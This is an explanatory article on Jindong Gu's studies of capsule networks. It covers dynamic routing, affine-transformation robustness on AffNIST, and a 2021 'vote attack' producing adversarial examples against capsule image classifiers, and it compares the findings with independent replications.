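# Jindong Gu's studies of whether capsule networks are more robust than convolutional networks

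## Capsule networks and the claim that they are more robust (2017 to 2019)

Capsule networks are image classifiers that Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google Brain in Toronto presented in 2017 as an alternative to the convolutional neural network (ConvNet), the standard tool for recognising objects in pictures. Jindong Gu, then a doctoral student of Volker Tresp at the University of Munich, asked whether capsule networks are more robust to altered images than ConvNets, as many researchers believed. He concluded that they are not, because a plain ConvNet with one averaging layer before its output handles shifted and rotated digits better. He also found that dynamic routing, the central mechanism of the 2017 design, can make a capsule network less robust.

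Gu spent the first part of his doctorate at Siemens and published three papers on the question. Gu and Tresp (2019) examined the routing in *Improving the Robustness of Capsule Networks to Image Affine Transformations*, which appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2020. Gu, Tresp and Baoyuan Wu, whom Gu knew from an internship at Tencent's AI Lab, then designed an attack specifically for capsule networks. Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021) compared the two kinds of network component by component in *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*. Gu included all three papers as chapters in his dissertation, *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models* (2022). He is now a Senior Researcher in the Torr Vision group, according to the University of Oxford's page *Jindong Gu*, and also works part-time at Google. He previously worked on the Gemini Safety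 team at DeepMind, according to a speaker biography from UCSP, a university in Peru.

### How a ConvNet classifies an image

A ConvNet slides small learned filters over the picture. At every position, it multiplies the numbers in the filter by the pixel values beneath them and sums the products, so a filter for vertical strokes produces a high number wherever there is a vertical stroke. The resulting grid of numbers is called a feature map. Later layers apply filters to the feature maps of earlier layers and respond to larger shapes. One or more fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input, then turn the last feature maps into a score for each class. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that sum to 1.

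Convolutional networks usually have pooling layers between their convolutions. Max-pooling divides a feature map into small blocks, often two by two, and passes on only the largest number in each block. This shrinks the map and makes the network tolerant of small shifts, since a stroke that moves by a pixel inside its block produces the same output, but it also discards the stroke's exact position. After several rounds of pooling, the network may still detect an object's parts but retain little about their relative positions. Gu and Tresp say this is why ConvNets fail to extrapolate to geometric changes absent from their training data. The usual remedy is to train on many transformed examples, which helps less when data are scarce.

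Hinton had objected to pooling for years. In a Reddit question session, which KDnuggets summarised in *Geoffrey Hinton talks about Deep Learning, Google and Everything* (2014), he called pooling "a big mistake" and its success "a disaster".

### Why Hinton's group proposed capsules

Hinton, Krizhevsky and Wang introduced capsules as an alternative in *Transforming Auto-encoders* (2011). They pointed out that a learned feature detector outputs a single number, whereas the hand-designed features of the time produced a whole vector, including the feature's pose (its position, orientation and size). They trained networks to output such vectors too. A capsule is a group of neurons whose outputs are read together as one vector.

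The expected benefit comes from the geometric relation between parts and wholes. If a network has the poses of a nose and a mouth, each implies a pose for the face, and when the implied poses coincide, a face is probably there. In the abstract of a 2019 lecture (York University, *Geoffrey Hinton*, 2021), Hinton explained that this should carry over to new viewpoints because a change of viewpoint alters the poses of all the parts in the same way, so their predictions still coincide. The numbers inside the capsules vary with the viewpoint, but the learned relation between part and whole stays fixed. Business Standard (2017), carrying a New York Times report, described the goal as recognising a coffee cup from any angle after learning it from only one.

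In *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017) also argued that a matrix mapping the pose of a part to the pose of the whole would let a network handle rotation, scaling and slant without exponentially more detectors or training data. A ConvNet handles shifts by repeating each detector across the image. To handle the other changes in the same way, it would need further copies for every combination, and the number of copies grows exponentially with the number of kinds of change. Ten settings each for rotation, slant, height and width would already require 10,000 copies of every detector. The alternative is to enlarge the labelled training set at a similar rate.

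### The CapsNet step by step

Sabour and colleagues' network, called CapsNet here, is shallow. It processes a 28 by 28 pixel image from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, as follows.

The first convolutional layer applies 256 filters of 9 by 9 pixels. The second produces 256 feature maps of 6 by 6, whose values the network groups into eight-dimensional vectors. This gives 32 × 6 × 6 = 1,152 primary capsules, each tied to one region of the image. The next layer has ten digit capsules, one for each class, with sixteen dimensions each.

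Each primary capsule *i* makes a prediction, or vote, for each digit capsule *j*. The vote is the capsule's vector $u_i$ multiplied by a learned transformation matrix $W_{ij}$:

$$\hat{u}_{j|i} = W_{ij}\,u_i$$

Every pair of primary capsule and class has its own matrix, 11,520 in all, containing about 1.5 million learned numbers. The total input to digit capsule *j* is a weighted sum of the votes for it:

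$$s_j = \sum_i c_{ij}\,\hat{u}_{j|i}$$

A squashing function then rescales this sum so that its length lies between 0 and 1, without changing its direction:

$$v_j = \frac{\|s_j\|^2}{1+\|s_j\|^2}\,\frac{s_j}{\|s_j\|}$$

An input of length 0.1 shrinks to a length of about 0.01, one of length 1 shrinks to 0.5, and one of length 10 shrinks to 0.99. The length of $v_j$ represents the probability that digit *j* is in the image, and its direction represents properties such as slant or thickness.

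Dynamic routing sets the weights $c_{ij}$. Training does not fix them; the network computes them afresh for each image. Every pair of capsules has a running score $b_{ij}$, which starts at zero. In each round the network turns the scores into weights, computes the digit capsules, and then raises each score by the scalar product of vote and result, a number that is large when the two point the same way:

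$$c_{ij} = \frac{\exp(b_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(b_{ik})}, \qquad b_{ij} \leftarrow b_{ij} + v_j\cdot\hat{u}_{j|i}$$

The weights of each primary capsule sum to 1 across the classes, so a larger weight for one class leaves less for the others. Sabour and colleagues recommended three rounds of routing.

A small example with two classes, A and B, and three lower capsules shows the effect. All the weights start at 0.5. The capsules' votes for A are (1,0), (1,0) and (0,1), and their votes for B sum to zero. The weighted sum for A is 0.5 × (2,1) = (1, 0.5), which has a squared length of 1.25. Squashing shortens it to (0.497, 0.248), with a length of 1.25/2.25 = 0.556. The output for B has length zero, so it adds nothing to any score.

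| Lower capsule | Vote for A | Agreement with A | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.497 | 0.5 | 0.622 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 0.497 | 0.5 | 0.622 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 0.248 | 0.5 | 0.562 |

All three weights rise because B does not compete for them, but the weights of the two matching votes rise more. With the new weights, the capsule for A grows to a length of 0.651 and turns slightly towards the majority. Another round would push it further the same way.

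Training uses a margin loss, computed for each class *k* and then added up:

$$L_k = T_k \max(0,\,0.9-\|v_k\|)^2 + 0.5\,(1-T_k)\max(0,\,\|v_k\|-0.1)^2$$

Here $T_k$ is 1 if digit *k* is present and 0 otherwise. The loss term for a digit is zero if the digit is present and its capsule is longer than 0.9, or if it is absent and its capsule is shorter than 0.1. Since each class has its own term, the network can detect two digits at once, which is difficult with a softmax over mutually exclusive classes.

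The last component is class-conditional reconstruction. During training, the network sets every digit capsule except the correct one to zero and passes the result to a decoder of three fully connected layers, which reconstructs the input image. The squared difference between the reconstruction and the original, multiplied by 0.0005, is added to the loss. This pushes the correct capsule's sixteen numbers to encode how the digit looks as well as which digit it is. The reconstruction later proved useful for detecting tampered inputs.

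### Two kinds of robustness

In his dissertation, Gu distinguishes natural from adversarial robustness. Natural robustness concerns changes that occur when someone takes or stores a picture: noise, blur, weather, compression, or an affine transformation, meaning a shift, rotation, scaling or shear (slant). Adversarial robustness concerns changes that an attacker chooses in order to cause an error, often too small for a person to notice.

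The first kind of test averages a classifier's performance over random alterations. The second searches for the worst alteration within a fixed limit, so a classifier can do well on one and badly on the other. Gu found this with vision transformers, a newer type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. They were more robust than ConvNets when natural noise corrupted a patch, but less robust when an attacker designed the patch.

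Hinton suggested as early as 2014 that capsules might be harder to fool, but the 2017 experiments include no adversarial attacks. They test robustness to natural changes, as do Gu's 2020 paper and his 2021 comparison with ConvNets. The 2021 vote attack paper tests adversarial robustness. The comparison paper also uses "robustness" more broadly, to include the recognition of overlapping digits and the readability of capsules.

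### The 2017 evidence

The main test used AffNIST, a set of transformed MNIST digits on a 40 by 40 pixel background. According to the University of Toronto's *affNIST* page, each digit is randomly rotated by up to 20 degrees either way, sheared by a factor of up to 0.2, and scaled by a factor of 0.8 to 1.2 in height and width. It can be shifted as far as the frame allows. (Gu and colleagues later gave the shear as up to 45 degrees, but a factor of 0.2 tilts a line by only about 11 degrees.) The page cites capsule research as a motive for the dataset, so the benchmark was not a neutral choice, although nothing in its construction obviously favours a CapsNet.

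Sabour and colleagues trained a CapsNet and a ConvNet with max-pooling on ordinary MNIST digits, placed at random positions on a background the size of an AffNIST image. The training images therefore included shifts, but only as much rotation, scaling and shear as occurs naturally in handwriting. On AffNIST, the CapsNet classified 79% of the images correctly and the ConvNet 66%.

The two networks were almost equally accurate on untransformed digits, at 99.23% and 99.22%, because the experimenters stopped training the CapsNet early. If the CapsNet had also been more accurate on ordinary digits, its lead on AffNIST might have reflected better digit recognition in general rather than robustness to transformations. Gu and Tresp adopted the same protocol for this reason, describing unequal accuracy as a confounding factor. Because the networks started level, their losses can be compared directly.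 Accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points for the CapsNet and 33 for the ConvNet. However, the protocol compares the networks at only one moment in training, and either might be more robust at another.

Thirteen points is a large gap, but Sabour and colleagues did not report its spread over repeated runs. The relative size of the networks is also unclear. Sabour and colleagues described the two as having a similar number of parameters, while Gu and colleagues list 35.4 million for the ConvNet and 13.5 million for the CapsNet. Either way, the CapsNet's advantage did not come from being bigger. In 2021, Gu and colleagues raised the more serious objection that the ConvNet was a weak baseline.

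Sabour and colleagues also claimed that capsule networks were better at recognizing overlapping digits and that each dimension of a capsule had a meaning people could interpret. On MultiMNIST, where two different digits lie on top of each other and their bounding boxes overlap by 80% on average, the CapsNet had an error rate of 5.2%, compared with 8.1% for a ConvNet with about twice as many parameters. When they changed one of a capsule's sixteen numbers in small steps and had the decoder redraw the digit, its strokes thickened, it leaned over, or the loop of a 6 grew. One dimension almost always controlled the digit's width.

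CapsNets did less well on photographs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, seven CapsNets combined had an error rate of 10.6%, about the same as ConvNets when they were first applied to that data. Sabour and colleagues attributed this partly to the varied backgrounds, since a CapsNet tends to account for everything in an image. At a Toronto conference in November 2017, Hinton called capsules "a much more robust way to detect objects" but warned that "until it works on large datasets, you shouldn't believe it", according to the University of Toronto's *How U of T's 'godfather' of deep learning is reimagining AI*. *Matrix Capsules with EM Routing* (Hinton, Sabour and Frosst, 2018) then introduced a second design, which replaced the vector with a four-by-four pose matrix and a separate unit for presence.

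It remained uncertain how much of this was due to routing. A CapsNet with a single routing round serves as a control without routing, because all scores start at zero and every vote gets the same weight. On plain MNIST, Sabour and colleagues measured an error of 0.29% with one round and 0.25% with three, but without the reconstruction loss, three rounds gave no improvement (0.34% with one and 0.35% with three). On overlapping digits, three rounds cut the error from 7.5% to 5.2%. They published no such control for AffNIST, and the CapsNet differed from the ConvNet in its matrices, squashing function and losses as well as its routing.

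## The 2020 finding that routing does not produce the robustness

Paik, Kwak and Kim (2019), in *Capsule Networks Need an Improved Routing Algorithm*, ran the control missing from the 2017 work. They compared five routing methods against equal weights, a few months before Gu and Tresp posted their results. They put a layer of capsules on top of ResNet-34, a standard ConvNet with 34 layers, and trained every version three times. On CIFAR-10, dynamic routing reached 88.4% accuracy with three rounds and 86.5% with ten. Equal weights reached 90.9%, and random weights reached 91.1%. Only one of the other four routing methods beat equal weights, by 0.15 points, which was well within the variation between runs.

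Routing did not help with transformed digits either. After training on digits rotated by up to 30 degrees, the network with dynamic routing recognised 59.1% of digits rotated by any angle, compared with 61.7% for the network with equal weights. On digits shifted away from the centre of the image, dynamic routing scored 96.4% and equal weights 99.0%. All five routing methods did worse than equal weights on both tests.

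Paik and colleagues traced part of the problem to a feedback loop. Each round multiplies a routing weight by the exponential of the agreement, then rescales the weights so that they sum to 1. Suppose a capsule's votes agree with class A by 1 and with class B by 0.5 in every round. The ratio of A's weight to B's grows by a factor of about 1.65 each round, and after ten rounds class A has 99% of the weight. In the trained networks, too, most weights fell to almost 0 after ten rounds while a few rose to almost 1. This effect, known as polarisation, commits each part to a single whole even where the evidence is weak.

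These experiments had one limitation as a test of the 2017 claim. For the CapsNet version, Paik and colleagues averaged the ConvNet's features over all positions before forming capsules, so the routing could not compare parts in different places. Gu and Tresp cited their results but went back to the original design.

### Two arguments about the routing weights

Gu and Tresp's first argument concerns training, which works by calculating how a small change to each number in the network would change the loss. A change to a vote has two effects. It alters the digit capsule directly, in proportion to the vote's weight. It also alters the agreement, which shifts the routing weights and through them all ten digit capsules. The gradient (the rate at which the loss changes) therefore has two terms:

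$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat{u}_{m|i}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial v_m}\frac{\partial v_m}{\partial s_m}\,c_{im} \;+\; \sum_j \frac{\partial L}{\partial v_j}\frac{\partial v_j}{\partial s_j}\,\hat{u}_{j|i}\,\frac{\partial c_{ij}}{\partial \hat{u}_{m|i}}$$

The second term takes more computation because the computer has to trace it back through every round of routing. Gu and Tresp derived that the whole gradient is roughly the first term multiplied by a constant, which only changes the size of the training steps. When they trained networks without the second term, accuracy fell on all four datasets, by between 0.1 and 0.6 points. The approximation is therefore good, though it may slightly reduce accuracy. The result doesn't settle whether routing is useful, because a network trained this way still computes the weights for each new image and uses them to classify it.

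The second argument goes further. In the input to a digit capsule, each routing weight multiplies a matrix, and the product is simply another matrix:

$$s_j = \sum_i c_{ij} W_{ij}\, u_i = \sum_i W'_{ij}\, u_i, \qquad W'_{ij} = c_{ij} W_{ij}$$

Gu and Tresp concluded that training can absorb the routing weights into the matrices, so a network without routing can learn the same thing.

A transformation matrix can absorb routing weights that stay the same for every image, but dynamic routing computes the weights separately for each image. Suppose a capsule outputs 1 and its matrix is the single number 2, so its vote is 2. In one image the other capsules' votes agree with it, so routing gives it a weight of 0.8 and it contributes 1.6. In another image they disagree, so its weight is 0.2 and it contributes 0.4. Without routing, the matrix would have to be 1.6 for the first image and 0.4 for the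 second, so no fixed matrix reproduces both.

Gu and Tresp also showed that, with or without routing, votes for the correct class agreed more as training went on, and votes for the wrong classes agreed less. So the matrices can learn to produce agreement without routing. The case against routing depends on experiments that test whether the resulting network is as accurate and robust as one with routing.

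### The experiments without routing

Gu and Tresp trained CapsNets in four ways, with five random starting points each. They used full dynamic routing, no routing, dynamic routing without the second gradient term, and a variant by Chen and Crandall that learns one weight per vote during training and uses the same weights for every image. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the spread over the five runs.

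| Routing | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic | 99.41 ± 0.08 | 92.12 ± 0.29 | 91.32 ± 0.19 | 74.64 ± 1.02 |
| Dynamic, second gradient term dropped | 99.29 ± 0.09 | 91.53 ± 0.22 | 90.75 ± 0.52 | 74.26 ± 0.94 |
| Learned, same for all images | 99.55 ± 0.04 | 92.58 ± 0.10 | 92.37 ± 0.29 | 76.43 ± 1.11 |
| None | 99.54 ± 0.04 | 92.53 ± 0.26 | 92.15 ± 0.29 | 76.28 ± 0.39 |

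Capsule networks without routing did better than those with dynamic routing on all four datasets. Some of the gaps are small relative to the spread, and the clearest is on SVHN. The third row tests the absorption argument in the one case where it strictly applies, when the weights are the same for all images. The matrices should then make the weights redundant, and apparently they do, since learned weights and no routing differ by at most 0.22 points.

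On the AffNIST test, which Gu and Tresp ran under the 2017 protocol, the CapsNet without routing classified 81.81% of the images correctly, against 79% with dynamic routing. However, they took the 79% from Sabour and colleagues' paper, so differences in implementation could account for some of the 2.8-point gap. The result is therefore stronger evidence that routing is unnecessary than that it does harm. The CapsNet without routing still scored almost 16 points higher than the 2017 ConvNet, so removing routing did not remove whatever gave capsules their advantage in that comparison. The network could also still separate overlapping digits.

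### One matrix for every position

After ruling out routing, Gu and Tresp found a weakness in the transformation matrices. Each primary capsule has its own matrices and covers one fixed patch of the image, so the matrix for a given patch and the digit 7 learns only from the parts of 7s that appeared in that patch during training. Rotating or enlarging a 7 can move its top bar to a patch where no such stroke appeared during training, which makes the vote from that patch's matrix unreliable. A ConvNet's convolutional layers do not have this problem because they apply the same filter everywhere.

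To fix this, Gu and Tresp used the same matrix for every primary capsule, giving each class one matrix instead of thousands. On a 40 by 40 pixel image, the 2017 design has 4,608 primary capsules, and its matrices hold 5.9 million numbers. Sharing leaves ten matrices of 8 by 16, or 1,280 numbers. An earlier capsule network had shared matrices to save parameters, but Gu and Tresp did it to improve robustness. They called their network Aff-CapsNet.

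One objection to sharing a matrix is that a nose and a chin lie in different places relative to the face, so each would seem to need its own matrix to predict where the face is. Gu and Tresp replied that capsule vectors have enough dimensions for a single matrix to serve all of them. This is plausible, but it departs from the geometric reasoning that motivated capsules. Gu and colleagues recognised in 2021 that with a shared matrix and equal weights, the layer amounts to an average over all positions.

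Aff-CapsNet without routing reached 93.21% (± 0.65) on AffNIST and 99.23% on ordinary digits. The best earlier capsule network not trained on AffNIST scored 90.12%, and two ConvNets that were trained on AffNIST scored 86.79% and 87.57%. Sharing the matrix accounts for 11.4 of the 14.2 points gained over the 2017 CapsNet. Sharing it also helped when Gu and Tresp kept dynamic routing, although accuracy then varied much more from run to run. They blamed polarised weights for this routed network's tendency to overfit the viewpoints in its training data.

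Gu and Tresp credited the robustness to the capsule architecture and did not treat these findings as a case against capsules. They presented capsules as a family of designs parallel to ConvNets that would be easier to use without a computationally heavy routing step. They asked other researchers, "What is the routing procedure really good for?" but did not call routing worthless.

### Weights that depend on the image

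Gu and Tresp's next capsule design, in *Interpretable Graph Capsule Networks for Object Recognition* (2020), suggests one possible answer. It replaced routing with attention, which computes weights in a single pass. Primary capsules of the same type form a graph, in which nearby positions have stronger links. For each class, the network scores every position using the capsule there and its neighbours, turns the scores into weights that sum to 1 across positions, and takes the weighted sum of the capsules. It then averages the results from 32 such graphs.

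Under dynamic routing, a capsule's weights sum to 1 across classes, so even a capsule that covers only background must contribute to at least one class. With attention, its weight can be near zero for every class. Gu and Tresp thought this explained why the new network gained most on photographs. With fewer than half the CapsNet's parameters, it scored 82.21% on CIFAR-10, compared with the CapsNet's 74.64%. On AffNIST it scored 80.45%, close to the CapsNet's score with or without routing.

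The graph network also did better than plain averaging of the votes, the no-routing method of their earlier paper. Since its weights differ from image to image, this is some evidence that image-specific weights can improve accuracy even though repeated rounds of agreement do not. Its advantage over an ordinary ConvNet was less clear. When the graph network used the 20-layer ResNet-20 to extract features, its error rate on CIFAR-10 was 7.99%, compared with 7.94% for the plain ResNet-20. On SVHN its error rate was lower, at 2.98% compared with 3.55%.

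### An independent test with 121 networks

The most extensive check is *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (2023), by Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues in Germany. They trained 121 capsule architectures with one to eight routing layers to test whether routing builds a parse tree, a hierarchy in which each part connects to the whole it belongs to and the connections change with the image.

They measured how much the routing weights vary between images, on a scale from 0 (the weights never change) to 1 (each capsule sends everything to one target per image and uses all targets equally often). In a network with four routing layers, trained for the AffNIST test, the layers scored 0.30, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.38. Multiplying each score by the number of working targets gives a rough count of the targets a capsule can choose among. That count was 3.8 in the last layer but 1.7 and 1.8 in the two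 middle layers, where the route was close to fixed.

Mitterreiter and colleagues attributed the more dynamic last layer to the classification loss, which acts directly on the digit capsules. The only routing layer in the 2017 CapsNet is its last layer. The best single-layer network in the study scored 0.31 on AffNIST. Static routing therefore explains the failure of deep capsule networks better than it explains Gu and Tresp's results, which came from a shallow network.

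Many capsules in the deeper networks also died, meaning their length stayed near zero for every image. In the network with four routing layers, 63% of the capsules in the fourth capsule layer were dead, and the share reached 84% in deep networks trained on CIFAR-10. The gradient for a capsule's outgoing matrix is proportional to the capsule's length, and the gradient for the capsule is proportional to the size of the matrix. Once both are small, neither can recover. The loss keeps capsules in the final layer from dying, but nothing does this for the layers in between.

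Mitterreiter and colleagues list accuracy for 21 of the AffNIST architectures with dynamic routing and with equal weights. Equal weights gave higher accuracy in every case, by three to eight percentage points, with scores of 88 to 92% against 84 to 88% for routing. These were the architectures that had scored highest with routing, so the selection favoured routing if anything. The same group trained both versions under the same protocol, so the comparison also avoids the weakness of Gu and Tresp's, which relied on a borrowed figure of 79%.

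On CIFAR-10, routing was more accurate than equal weights in 19 of the 21 architectures listed by Mitterreiter and colleagues and tied in the other two, although they write that equal weights did better there too. Most of the leads were one to three points, and selection may have produced some of them. In three of the deeper networks, though, training with equal weights failed almost completely, with accuracies of 13 to 21%. Paik and colleagues and Gu and Tresp had both found equal weights better on CIFAR-10. The evidence that dynamic routing does not make a CapsNet robust to affine transformations is consistent across the three groups, but routing's effect on accuracy for photographs seems to depend on the architecture.

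### Routing in recent capsule networks

Routing remained the main subject of capsule research. Harilal and Patil (2022), in *Effectiveness of the Recent Advances in Capsule Networks*, said that routing is what distinguishes capsule networks and found that researchers had concentrated on modifying it. Some researchers still use the 2017 procedure. *Enhancing Antimicrobial Molecule Prediction via Dynamic Routing Capsule Networks* (2025) applies it to chemistry, and *PR-CapsNet* (2025), which presents a network for graph data, describes it as a core component of capsule networks.

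*The Convergence of Dynamic Routing between Capsules* (2025) defends routing by proving that the repeated rounds converge and giving a formula for the quantity they minimise. But it also reports that the choice of routing algorithm usually only polarises the weights, without changing the classification. The proof does not answer the earlier criticism, because Paik and colleagues saw routing converge towards this polarised state.

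In 2021, Hinton proposed GLOM, a different way to build parse trees that has no routing. Zeng, Song and colleagues (2025) write in *Agreement aware and dissimilarity oriented GLOM* that existing versions need a lot of computation and struggle to produce the matching vectors that should mark parts of the same object. In *IBCapsNet*, Xiang, Yang and Zhao (2026) take another approach and seek robustness to noise with an information bottleneck, a constraint that pushes a network to discard details it does not need for its task.

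Recent designers who drop the iterations often do so to save computation. For this reason, Konstantinou, Leontidis and colleagues (2025), in *EquiCaps*, used a small network to compute each capsule's weights in one pass. Their full network learns without class labels and predicts how far a three-dimensional object has rotated. It explained 78% of the variation in rotation, compared with 74% for an earlier capsule method and 77% for a ConvNet trained specifically on that task. Capsules can evidently encode pose well without repeated rounds of routing.

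Hu, Han and colleagues (2025) compared a one-pass method with dynamic routing in *MSPCaps*. Their method weights votes by how well capsules from a fine and a coarse version of the same image region agree. On CIFAR-10, it scored 88.71% in a small network and 92.88% in a large one, while dynamic routing scored 87.46% and 92.56%. It also used at least a quarter fewer parameters. The two methods combined the image scales differently, so the gain may not come from the weighting. Hu and colleagues did not train a version with equal weights, so it is unclear whether either kind of routing improves on a plain average.

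## The 2021 attack on the votes inside a capsule network

Dynamic routing did not help capsule networks with shifted and rotated digits, but it seemed to protect them from adversarial attacks. One attack fooled a ConvNet on every test image, while a CapsNet still classified about one in six correctly. Gu, Wu and Tresp (2021), in *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks*, showed that most of this advantage disappeared when the attacker left the routing out of the calculation.

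### How gradient-based attacks work

Adversarial examples are images altered to make a classifier fail. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows all the network's parameters and can calculate how a small change in each pixel value would affect the loss. With the network held fixed, the attacker uses these gradients to adjust the image, much as training uses gradients to adjust the network.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step. It moves every pixel value by the same small amount ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss:

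$$\delta = \epsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct class and $\delta$ the change. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose ε is 0.031, about 8 of the 255 brightness levels, and the loss has a slope of 0.05 in each number. Changing every number by ε in the direction that raises the loss increases it by roughly 3,072 × 0.031 × 0.05 = 4.8. If the signs were random, the changes would mostly cancel and the loss would typically shift by less than 0.1, which is why a network can tolerate noise and still fail under attack.

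Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recalculates the gradient after each one, and trims the total change back to the limit. The basic iterative method (BIM) is very similar. Two other common attacks, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner (C&W), search for the smallest change that causes an error.

Researchers usually report robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly after the attack. This number is an upper limit on the network's real robustness, because a better attack may find harmful changes that the first one missed.

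### Early claims and a dissent

In the abstract of their 2018 paper on matrix capsules, Hinton and colleagues reported "far more resistance to white box adversarial attacks" than their baseline ConvNet had. In 2019, Hahn, Pyeon and Kim reported greater robustness for self-routing capsules, which use learned routing instead of routing by agreement. In 2020, Qin, Frosst and colleagues proposed that a CapsNet could also detect attacks. The network redraws the image from the winning capsule and flags the input if the two images differ too much. If an attacker has altered a 4 so that the network classifies it as a 9, the redrawn digit should look like a 9 and reveal the attack.

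Other results were less favourable. *CapsAttacks* (2019) noted that earlier work had already shown that capsule networks are not immune to attack, then compared one with ConvNets of five and nine layers on German traffic signs. In *On the Vulnerability of Capsule Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, Michels, Uelwer and colleagues (2019) ran four attacks on four datasets, using pairs of networks with almost equal accuracy on ordinary images. They measured the average size of the change each attack needed, so a larger number means a more robust network. The boundary attack uses no gradients, and the universal attack uses a single change that works on many images. Each cell gives the ConvNet's result first and the capsule network's second.

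| Dataset | C&W | Boundary | DeepFool | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.40 / 1.82 | 3.07 / 3.26 | 1.07 / 2.02 | 6.71 / 11.45 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.51 / 0.50 | 1.24 / 0.93 | 0.31 / 0.55 | 2.61 / 5.31 |
| SVHN | 0.67 / 0.60 | 2.42 / 1.88 | 0.41 / 0.80 | 2.46 / 8.59 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.37 / 0.23 | 1.38 / 0.72 | 0.23 / 0.16 | 2.45 / 2.70 |

Michels and colleagues found that the capsule network needed a larger change to be fooled than the convolutional network in nine of sixteen comparisons, including all four on MNIST but only one on CIFAR-10. These results are more mixed than their conclusion that capsule networks "can be fooled as easily as convolutional neural networks". They used a different capsule architecture for CIFAR-10, so the difference between the two datasets may come from the architecture as much as from the images.

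One of their side results anticipated the 2021 paper. The universal attack needed a much larger change when they computed it on a capsule network than on a ConvNet, yet the smaller changes from the ConvNet also worked on capsule networks. The direct attack had therefore failed to find smaller changes that would have worked.

### Leaving the routing out of the attack

Gu and colleagues compared ResNet-18, an 18-layer ConvNet, with a CapsNet that used the same ResNet-18 layers to form 1,024 primary capsules and then applied dynamic routing. The two were about equally accurate on ordinary images. ResNet-18 scored 92.2% on CIFAR-10 and 94.5% on SVHN, while the CapsNet scored 92.8% and 94.2%. Every result is an average over five runs.

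The standard way to attack a CapsNet is to treat the lengths of its output capsules as class scores and apply FGSM or PGD. The gradient then has to pass back through every round of routing. The vote attack replaces the routed sum with a plain average of the *N* votes for each class:

$$\tilde{v}_j=\mathrm{squash}\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \hat{u}_{j|i}\Big)$$

The attacker looks for a change to the image that raises the loss computed from $\tilde{v}_j$, then gives the altered image to the complete network, which still classifies it using routing. Apart from a constant factor, the average is the same calculation as in Gu and Tresp's CapsNet without routing.

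To see how attacks succeed, Gu and colleagues compared the direction of each vote with that of the output capsule. On unmodified images, most votes for the correct class point in roughly the same direction as its capsule. Under the standard attack, most are nearly at right angles to it and add almost nothing to its length. The votes for the leading wrong class grow longer and receive more weight. The vote attack also makes more of the votes for the correct class point away from that class's capsule.

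They conjectured that the standard attack is weaker because routing obscures the gradient, a known problem in testing defences called gradient obfuscation. If the calculated gradient is misleading, an attack that follows it fails even though a change within the allowed size would fool the network, so the network looks more robust than it is.

The conjecture is hard to reconcile with Gu and Tresp's 2020 derivation, in which including the gradient through the routing weights roughly multiplies the rest of the gradient by a constant. A positive constant doesn't change the sign of any gradient component, and FGSM and PGD use only the signs. Either the approximation fails on attacked images, or the vote attack is strong because it weights all votes equally. Gu and colleagues did not report an attack that kept the routing weights but treated them as fixed, which would distinguish the two explanations.

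### The results under PGD

The table gives robust accuracy in per cent. Each pixel value could change by at most 0.031 for CIFAR-10 and 0.047 for SVHN. In adversarial training, the network learns from adversarial examples generated during training.

| Dataset | Training | ResNet-18 | CapsNet, standard attack | CapsNet, vote attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 0 | 17.30 | 4.83 |
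| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 43.91 | 45.49 | 43.65 |
| SVHN | Ordinary | 0.06 | 34.82 | 8.11 |
| SVHN | Adversarial | 36.05 | 33.40 | 30.44 |

With ordinary training, the vote attack removed about three quarters of the CapsNet's lead on both datasets. The two attacks made alterations that were similar in size in most cases and looked alike, so larger changes don't explain the vote attack's greater effect. The vote attack was also somewhat faster with PGD, taking 415 milliseconds per image compared with 472 for the other attack.

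After adversarial training, the CapsNet no longer had a lead over the ResNet. The difference of 0.26 points on CIFAR-10 is smaller than the spread between runs, and the ResNet was ahead by more than five points on SVHN. The ResNet was also more accurate on unmodified CIFAR-10 images, at 79.5% against 75.0%. When Gu and colleagues added the vote attack to the CapsNet's training, its robust accuracy under that attack rose to 44.12% on CIFAR-10 and 34.92% on SVHN, roughly level with the ResNet. The comparison after adversarial training matters more than the one after ordinary training, because with ordinary training both networks got nearly every attacked image wrong.

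The same kind of network, attacked under the same limit, appeared much more robust to some versions of the attack than to others. Squashing each vote before averaging gave a robust accuracy of 4.06% on CIFAR-10, close to the result for the main version. Computing a separate loss for each vote and averaging the losses gave 43.31%, because a few strong votes dominated the gradient.

The CapsNet kept more of its lead under other attacks. On SVHN, its robust accuracy under the vote version of DeepFool was 39.31%, compared with 3.05% for the ResNet. Under C&W, the figures were 27.94% and 2.16%. The vote attack was more effective than the standard attack in all these tests, but it did not always close the gap between the two networks.

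A transfer experiment in the same paper casts further doubt on the CapsNet's remaining lead. Of the adversarial CIFAR-10 images that Gu and colleagues made for a ResNet-18, 97.5% also fooled the CapsNet, which they attributed to the ResNet-18 layers it contains. If that rate covers the whole test set, the CapsNet classified only about 2.5% of the images correctly, fewer than under the vote attack, even though the images were made without using the capsules.

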